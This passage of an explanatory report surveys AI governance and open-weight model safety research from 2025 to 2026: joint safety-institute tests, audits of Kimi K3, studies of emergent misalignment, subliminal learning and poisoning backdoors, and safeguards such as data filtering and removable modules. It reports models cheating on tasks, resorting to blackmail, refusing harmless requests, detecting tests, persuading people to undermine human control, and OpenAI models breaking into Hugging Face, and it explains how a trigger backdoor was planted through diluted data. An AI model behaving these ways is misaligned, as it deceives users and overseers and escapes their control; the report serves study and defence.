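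Guterres attended the signing and defended WAICO on grounds of legitimacy. He said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that Beijing and Washington are both preoccupied with who may have AI and pay too little attention to what the models do. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face that month were running on American chips in an American company's private test environment, so neither export bans nor training courses in Shanghai would have stopped them. Chatham House also cites AISI research published the same week, in which every model tested sometimes cheated to achieve its objective. If models from many developers share this fault, countries gain more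 from being able to test for it than from choosing the right supplier.

### What the joint tests found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has done more than any other programme to spread the capacity to check AI, though it is one of the smallest. Several governments formed it in November 2024 to bring together their new testing bodies. It now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The members have published three joint exercises.

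| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and UK | The same nine as in the second |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (open-weight) | One closed and one open-weight model; two further open models for hacking |
| Subject | Arithmetic, reading and general knowledge | Handling of harmful requests | Fraud, leaks of private information, and hacking |
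| Languages | 14, in the general knowledge test | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leak tests |

The first exercise was a rehearsal that did not measure safety, but it showed that an institute testing alone could publish a score without realising how much it depended on the institute's own choices. All three institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the British and American scores were 94.8% and 96.4%. The teams shared their code and found that their software extracted answers differently and cut the model off at different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3% to 82.7% largely because the institutes had written different instructions for the model.

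The second exercise tested whether safeguards work outside English. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, along with "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. An AI judge graded the answers, and native speakers then checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the two models tested, one gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Most languages did slightly worse than English. The gap with English was much wider for jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 percentage points below the best of the other languages.

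The native speakers also disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the judge had passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned possible legal issues but explained what the test would need. The judge passed this answer, but the human reviewer failed it. An institute with no Japanese or Telugu speakers could not have known how often its judge was wrong in those languages.

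Reviewers also used local knowledge to find faults in the tests. Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, and found that some prompts no longer described anything illegal.

In the third exercise, the models acted as agents, using tools such as email and bank transfers to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower pass rates for this exercise, averaging about 46% for the closed model and 23% for the open-weight one. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or lacked the skill to finish one. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The AI judges did worse than in the second exercise, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, and they tended to make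 the most errors in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

Most of this is evidence about misuse, since the testers usually played a malicious user. Two parts of the third exercise bear on alignment. Some tasks were innocent but vague, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. A well-aligned agent should have noticed the problem or asked what the user wanted. The testers also saw agents remark that they were in a simulation, at least seven times in English alone. Sometimes an agent carried out a harmful action while warning against doing it in the real world. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned similarly during the PyPI incident, when its environment was real. Seah and colleagues did not count these remarks in the other languages, so nobody knows whether the behaviour varies by language.

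The nine participants did not test the models independently. Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages of the second exercise, and the others mostly translated prompts and checked answers. Nearly all the prompts were translated from existing test sets, so any danger the original writers had overlooked was missing in every language. Kenya partly addressed this in the third exercise by writing 10 of the 79 fraud tasks itself. But sharing the work also reduced the resources each country needed to take part. Singapore supplied the computing and software, while Kenya needed people who spoke Swahili and knew how fraud works there. Putting the full set of 699 prompts to two models gives a native speaker about 1,400 answers to read, which is tedious but feasible for a country with no AI data centre.

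The institutes have little power over developers, and most of the models they tested together were already public. The network now describes its purpose more cautiously. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute helped lead the first exercise but is not among the participants in the other two, although the third used some of its software. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

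It is still producing useful work. In July 2026 its members finished their first joint guide for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and keep records. Members plan to work next on agents, the area where the third exercise showed testing methods were weakest.

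### Help in return for inspection

Countries that supply AI could ask for inspection in return, as suppliers of nuclear technology did. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the United States and other suppliers would help countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes these uses and runs safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting material to weapons. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has. Inspectors compare the records with what they measure, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty made this a general bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection and keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

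The results were mixed. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In 1974, India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear explosion. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Training and equipment for a civil programme made a weapons programme cheaper and more tempting.

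Nicholas Miller disagreed in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such a programme adds technical skill, but it attracts foreign attention, so others are more likely to detect secret weapons work. It also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations depend on foreign suppliers. Both findings could be right, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller looked at energy programmes. Help raises a country's ability to do harm, and whether it also improves oversight depends on what the supplier can see and what it can later withhold.

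Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, adapted the idea to AI in *Chips for Peace* (2024). He proposed that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, including with countries that would otherwise miss out, and working together to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments, for instance by controlling chip exports. The plan remains a proposal. The Diffusion Rule's larger quotas for countries that signed security agreements were a partial version, as are the conditions on the Gulf sales, but both were mainly about where chips go and who can use them.

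The comparison works fairly well for chips. Inspectors can count them, and a country that wants to keep up must keep buying. If the leaders' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that stops receiving new chips will see its computing power relative to theirs fall to about a sixth of its former level after two years. But its old chips become more useful as algorithms improve, so cutting off its supply can keep it away from the frontier, though not from abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

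The comparison with nuclear material fails for model weights. If someone removes eight kilograms of plutonium from a store, an inspector can find the shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory can't reveal that a copy was made. Reactors also need refuelling, while a copied model can run indefinitely on any suitable chips.

Published weights also give suppliers less to offer in exchange for inspections. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, a government could download a very capable model without agreeing to any. It would still need chips to run the model widely, and might want the newest closed models, but it could refuse strict terms more easily than a country that needed a reactor. Chips for Peace therefore depends on its members staying well ahead of the models others publish, or persuading China to join.

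More importantly for alignment, the most capable and least understood AI models are in the supplier countries. The nuclear bargain requires inspections in the countries that receive help and exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the main early suppliers. Copying Atoms for Peace directly would therefore send inspectors to Kenya or India but not to the American companies whose models attacked Hugging Face and PyPI. O'Keefe's first commitment partly avoids this problem by requiring members to regulate their own developers, but members would still be judging themselves unless outsiders could check.

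A government buying chips or subscriptions could make that access a condition of purchase, requiring that its own testers or an international team examine the model in the country's languages before it goes on sale there. The joint exercises suggest that such testers would find faults the developer had missed. A small country has little leverage to demand this alone, but the 163 countries that sent delegations to Geneva make up most of the market.

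## 2025 to 2026: what outside researchers have learned from open models

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main kinds of access that a government with the right to examine a model could request. With *black-box* access, an auditor sends requests and reads the answers, as a paying customer does. With *white-box* access, the auditor has the weights and can observe the model's internal activity, retrain it and copy it. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. In early 2024, outside auditors of leading closed models mostly had black-box access, as far as the public knew.

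### What the weights add

Casper and colleagues compared a black-box audit to judging software without reading its source code. An auditor can try only a tiny share of possible requests and may miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

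An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a request would push the model hardest towards a bad answer. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities, or study its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. Anyone can repeat a test on the same weights years later, whereas a company may change or retire a model it sells.

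Developers can also allow this without publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. An invited auditor could also see the training data and code, which open releases usually leave out. The distinctive benefit of open release is that anyone can audit the model without an invitation.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much white-box tools help. The researchers trained 56 versions of an open-weight Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58%, was a black-box one. A second AI wrote many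 varied openings, and the model continued them as raw text, outside its usual chat format. White-box tools helped with some models, made little difference with others, and in one case reduced success to 22.3%.

This is a real problem for the claim that auditors need weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) had already argued that black-box access has its own advantages, such as working on any kind of model. But many paid services accept only formatted conversations, so a customer could not use the best tool on them. The researchers also needed weights to build models with known faults. Without those models, they could not have measured how many faults an auditor misses.

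*AuditBench* also offers evidence on whether more auditors find more faults. The agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When given transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animal welfare in 37. More runs of the same agent would mostly find the same faults, while a different method found others.

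### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave alarming replies to questions unrelated to code, including that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Nobody had asked for such replies, so this is evidence about alignment and not just misuse. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. They didn't need open weights to discover it, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o as a service.

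Open models were more useful for finding out how general the effect was. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, point out that the original study's best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with the same model trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became more misaligned in each of two runs. Three others did so in one run.

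The researchers also saved copies of the open models throughout training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI's service didn't provide intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers could only lower the learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

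Other studies disagree about how large a model has to be to show the effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that in the Qwen2.5 family it appears abruptly between 14 and 32 billion parameters, far below the 200 billion that Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest. The training data probably matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment with medical data in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with at most 9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

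Outsiders can afford to investigate such disagreements. Each fine-tuning run in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) took 20 to 75 minutes on one chip. If the chip rented for $3 an hour, a run would cost less than $4.

### Traits hidden in training data

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student began to favour the same animal. If harmful traits can spread this way, reading the training data will not reveal them. The teacher and student have to start from the same weights, so the danger arises mainly when developers train one version of a model on the output of another.

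The effect was most reliable in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, therefore investigated it in open models at the University of Chicago. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights, W₀, alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, to adjust them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

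α sets the strength of the adjustment, and the rank r sets how many numbers are trained. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning grew stronger and then weaker as the LoRA rank rose, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Most of the effect went away when the researchers switched off the LoRA adapter at the word "Qwen" in that prompt, which they could not have done through a paid service.

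Their result makes subliminal learning look less threatening, but a related discovery in November 2026 is harder to dismiss. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. Adding harmless data had created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger.

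Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (listing numbers) and the trigger (Michael), so these examples don't determine how much each contributes to the German. Suppose the two contributions add up to 1. Training tends to favour the task, so the student could assign 0.9 to the task and 0.1 to the name, in which case mentioning Michael in an ordinary conversation has little effect. The clean lists contain the task without German, which forces the task's share towards 0 and the name's towards 1.

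The same thing happened with misaligned behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained models on examples of cheating at tasks, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Qwen3-8B trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. The rate rose to 15.7% when the training set was 20% cheating examples and 80% clean ones. An inspector who tests each dataset separately could therefore approve two that are harmful together. The language experiments used LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' warning may apply to them, but Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained all the weights of a small image classifier.

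### Reading traits and repairing them

Researchers can use persona vectors to detect and change a model's character. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they record the model's activations when it displays a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it does not. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages. Researchers can monitor the trait by measuring activity along this vector, or suppress it by subtracting some of the vector from the activations. The original work, by a team that included Anthropic staff and fellows, used small Qwen and Llama models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. With a closed model, only the developer or someone with comparable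 access could use either method.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used open models to test whether AI can do alignment research (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

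Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, who could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while each person submitted an idea without seeing any results. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using test data. Other researchers can check the retraining because the code is published and the models are open. Outsiders can't repeat a further experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, in which automated researchers used about 2,400 training examples to bring it close to the released model's scores on the ten faults.

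### Who did the work

| Work | Main models | Could outsiders have done it through a paid service? | Anthropic staff or fellows among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of emergent misalignment | GPT-4o | Yes, and they did | No |
| Retest by Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o and 12 open models | Only in part | No |
| Discovery of subliminal learning | OpenAI models and Qwen2.5 | Yes, for the most part | Yes |
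| Retest by Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 | No | No |
| Persona vectors | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | No | Yes |
| Hidden behaviours, by Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | Only in part | Yes |
| Automated researchers, by Chen and colleagues | Small open models | No | Yes |
| Diluted poison, by Clarke and colleagues | Qwen3 and Gemma 3 | Probably, for the most part | Yes |

Five of these eight projects had authors from Anthropic or its fellows programme, so the term "outside researchers" is only partly accurate. Anthropic's staff could have used Claude for much of this work, but then hardly anyone else could have checked it. The two university retests are the best evidence that wide access improves scrutiny. In them, people with no stake in the original findings showed that one effect was uncommon and often avoidable, and that the other depended on a particular training method.

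### Independent tests of Chinese open models

These projects mostly used open models to study how training goes wrong. Fewer people have checked how the leading open models behave as released, and the models' developers often reveal little. Stephen Casper reviewed the safety reporting for popular open-weight models and found it inconsistent and thin (talk in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). Concordia AI, which monitors 15 Chinese and foreign developers, similarly complains in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that developers publish self-assessments that nobody has independently verified. Publishing weights doesn't make a company transparent in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest overall grade to Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, partly for relatively strong transparency.

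*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) is one of the broadest independent comparisons. It put 24 models through 904 scenarios in which behaving well had some downside, such as admitting an error or accepting a shutdown. Another AI graded the answers from 1 to 5, and people checked a sample of the grades. Closed models scored 0.65 points higher on average than open ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90% of the scenarios, while three Chinese open models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, each passed about 66%. Those three still did slightly better than two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Petrova and Burden judged the models by their answers, so they didn't need the weights.

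Governments have concentrated on misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on how well the model could hack and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI, the American government's testing institute, and UK AISI released the assessment four days before Moonshot published the model's weights on July 27, 2026. The nonprofit SaferAI also tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with hacking and biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Neither result shows whether either model deceives honest users.

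Yong, Mahajan and colleagues had published an independent safety evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, in April. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) found that nobody had published an alignment audit of K3 when its weights came out, and he carried one out himself within two weeks. He tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, with its filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and on another company's servers without either.

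| Test | Moonshot's service | Another host |
|---|---|---|
| Resorts to blackmail in a fictional office scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Stays honest under pressure | 94% | 51% |
| Tries to persuade people to undermine human control of AI | 7% | 95% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

Agarwal rented access in both cases, but the comparison was possible because K3's open weights let another company host it. The comparison showed that Moonshot's filter accounted for most refusals of harmless requests. The other gaps are harder to explain because the reasoning and the filter changed together. During the audit, OpenAI revoked Agarwal's API key, citing "prohibitive biological use", after he had run tests of biological knowledge. A company that sells access can interrupt an audit that its systems wrongly flag as misuse.

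The blackmail results need careful interpretation because Anthropic researchers wrote the scenario and published it in 2025. Agarwal read 100 of K3's transcripts and judged that the model recognised a test in every one; 53 mentioned Anthropic by name. Further audits with the same scenario would therefore reveal little about how K3 behaves when it believes the situation is real. Public tests help outsiders compare models, but they also let developers and their models learn the tests.

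Small samples can also mislead. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that a political censorship test of Kimi K2 showed an 88-point gap between sensitive questions and comparable ones with eight prompts, but only a 9-point gap with 32.

China's own testers have more resources but reveal less. The state-backed institute CAICT assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. However, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous. Users therefore can't tell which model is the riskiest.

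### How many eyes

Supporters of open models often cite open-source software, where anyone can read the code. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up its advantage in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Two famous security failures show how much this advantage depends on enough people reading the code.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. It let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and nobody reported the bug for two years, although anyone could read the code. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. In early 2014, a Google engineer found the bug by reading the code line by line, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently by testing the software from outside.

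In 2024 someone nearly placed a backdoor in much of the world's Linux software through xz, a small compression tool maintained by one exhausted volunteer. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the volunteer's trust and became a co-maintainer. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in what looked like test files. The script that activated it was included only in the packaged releases, so reading the public code repository was not enough to reveal the attack. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a machine took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor about five weeks after the first infected release, before it reached most users.

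Both cases support open access in one respect. Freund noticed odd behaviour from outside, but he had to look inside the software to explain it, and he could publish what he found without permission. However, weights are harder to read than source code, and whoever examines an open-weight model usually lacks the training data, where somebody might have hidden a backdoor. Like Jia Tan's test files, Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists looked harmless until they were combined with something else.

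Open models are also harder to repair. The fix for Heartbleed was short and free, yet when the security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet for vulnerable servers, he found about 600,000 at first, 318,000 a month later and 309,000 a month after that. In Agarwal's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro used blackmail 98% of the time. DeepSeek could train a better-behaved version, but people would have to replace every copy and redo any fine-tuning they had done. Discoveries about training are easier to use after release, because anyone who fine-tunes a model can follow Schreiber and Goldstein's advice to stop early.

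The models that researchers study most closely are further behind the frontier than AISI's figure of four to seven months, which is the lag of the best open models in hacking. The best open models are expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even in compressed form it needs at least ten Nvidia H200 chips just to hold it. Researchers therefore choose small, older models. Clarke and colleagues, for example, published a study in November 2026 of Qwen3-8B, which came out in April 2025. Several of these experiments suggest that emergent misalignment appears only in larger models. If so, other faults may as well, and experiments on small models would miss them.

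After Heartbleed, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies agreed to fund work on OpenSSL and similar projects. The code had been open all along, but it took money to get people to examine it regularly. Anthropic funds a good deal of the alignment research on open models, so a competitor of the companies that publish those models has considerable influence over which faults researchers look for in them.

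## 2025 to 2026: building safeguards that survive release

A developer can't repair copies of a model that other people hold, so any protection for a published model has to be built into the file before anyone downloads it. Most safeguards, such as request filters and account bans, run on the developer's servers and aren't part of the download. When British and American testers compared Kimi K3 with American closed models in July 2026, they tested the closed models without these safeguards to measure what the models could do. The safeguards remain on in the public versions, as TechInformed noted.

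Refusals trained into a model remain when its weights are released, but users can easily remove them because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that lack that knowledge.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), including staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, tried this with biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For others, they first removed documents on topics related to biological weapons. An automatic search for listed words, such as "pathogen", flagged about 8% of documents. A small classifier could then check these and keep the harmless ones, which took less than 1% of the computation used in training. In the strictest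 version, the team skipped this check and removed every flagged document.

The team tested what the models had learned with expert-written multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would get 46% of the original questions right, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably drop.

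The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Most fine-tuning has harmless aims, but even harmless retraining can undo some safeguards. Retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful topics, but filtering survived it.

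These results are a large improvement on earlier methods, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training data, and O'Brien and colleagues don't consider it a large amount. They expect getting expert text to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the makers of their test spent more than $200,000 on its questions and documents. The models were also weak for their time, and multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through months of laboratory work. Training the models on false biology to strengthen the protection didn't help and often raised their scores.

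Filtering also can't stop a model from understanding a dangerous document that someone gives it. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood every test.

### Removable modules

Filtering requires someone to decide which documents are dangerous, and mistakes may matter more as models improve. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that labelling is expensive at scale and that larger models learn more from fewer examples. If a filter catches 99% of a million dangerous documents, 10,000 remain, and a strong model might learn a lot from them.

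Filtering also produces a single model for everybody, including the vaccine researcher who needs the biology that was removed. A developer could train a separate model for each kind of user, but few could afford to. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The researchers, mostly from the American company AE Studio and working with Anthropic staff, add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about that subject, only the module's weights change. The developer can later switch the module off for most customers, or delete it before publishing the weights. Since each module can be present or absent, one training run with four modules gives 16 versions of the model, which would take 16 runs with filtering.

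Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on the subject. AE Studio adds that the knowledge stayed removed when the team simulated attempts to retrain it into the model, and that the method's advantage grew with model size. A leading "unlearning" method, which trains a finished model to forget, lost almost all its effect in the same test. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any model it sells. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nevertheless cited modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, according to AE Studio.

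GRAM's security drawback compared with filtering is that the developer keeps the dangerous version of the model and has to protect it from theft. A developer that filters its data never has that version.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that already exist. It is designed for "mixture-of-experts" models, a group that includes Kimi K3. Such a model contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a score for each piece of text and uses only the highest-scoring few. The method adds a set of removable experts, H, and trains the model on two kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the experts in H and the router. Ordinary text changes only the original experts and the router, which works with adjusted scores:

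r̃ᵢ(x) = rᵢ(x) if expert i is not in H, and −∞ if it is

A score of −∞ means the router can never choose that expert. The original experts therefore learn to handle ordinary text alone, and the hazardous knowledge they already had fades because nothing in their training maintains it. The developer then deletes H. This would take much less compute than retraining a large model from scratch. However, the method starts from a model that has already learned the hazardous material, and retraining has often undone safeguards added at that stage.

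### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried removing dangerous material from the training of a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, the company noticed the model steadily improving at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training text and security exercises among the tasks the model practised by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

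The company then tested two versions of the model on the same tasks. In each task, the model received a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed vulnerability. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the one Moonshot released solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

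The cuts prevented only a sixth of the improvement from further training. The score would have risen by 57.2 points without them and still rose by 47.7 points with them. Although the cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, the model that Moonshot published is far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

This result is disappointing for data removal, but it isn't a fair test of filtering as O'Brien and colleagues practised it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot removed data after the model had learned a great deal, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Moonshot's experiment can't show how much of the remaining hacking skill came from filtering late and how much came from the nature of hacking.

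Moonshot did achieve its more modest aim of not publishing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above an open rival to below it. Moonshot also says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This argument measures marginal risk against a moving baseline, so whenever closed models improve, Moonshot's rule permits a more dangerous open release.

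Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but outsiders can't repeat it without the uncut version, which Moonshot thought too risky to release. O'Brien and colleagues could publish their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones because none of them was capable enough to be dangerous. As models improve, outsiders will be less able to check how much this kind of safeguard achieves.

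### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

Some of the knowledge useful for biological weapons consists of precise facts, such as how a particular virus behaves, that appear in a small share of documents. A model trained without those documents can't easily work the facts out, but it can still help a student with cell biology or a programmer with a website.

Hacking depends more on skill. Fixing a bug requires reading unfamiliar code, working out where it fails, and writing something that triggers the failure. Exploiting a vulnerability takes much the same skills, so a model that practises fixing bugs on thousands of programming tasks will also get better at hacking. The necessary facts are often in the code itself, and Moonshot's test supplied the code. O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtering was weakest when the model received the relevant information along with the question,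 and hacking tasks nearly always include some of that information.

A developer could remove much more programming material, but the model would then program poorly, few people would choose it, and it would be less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that seldom get a security review. GRAM might reduce this conflict between safety and usefulness by letting approved defenders use a security module. That would only work if hacking skill can be confined to a module, and Moonshot's result is a reason to doubt that it can.

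### Why removing knowledge doesn't fix misaligned goals

Removing knowledge from a model limits what it can do, whether a criminal is using it or it is acting on its own, but doesn't change its aims. A misaligned model that knows little about viruses is safer than one that knows a lot, though it may still deceive its users or ignore an instruction to stop.

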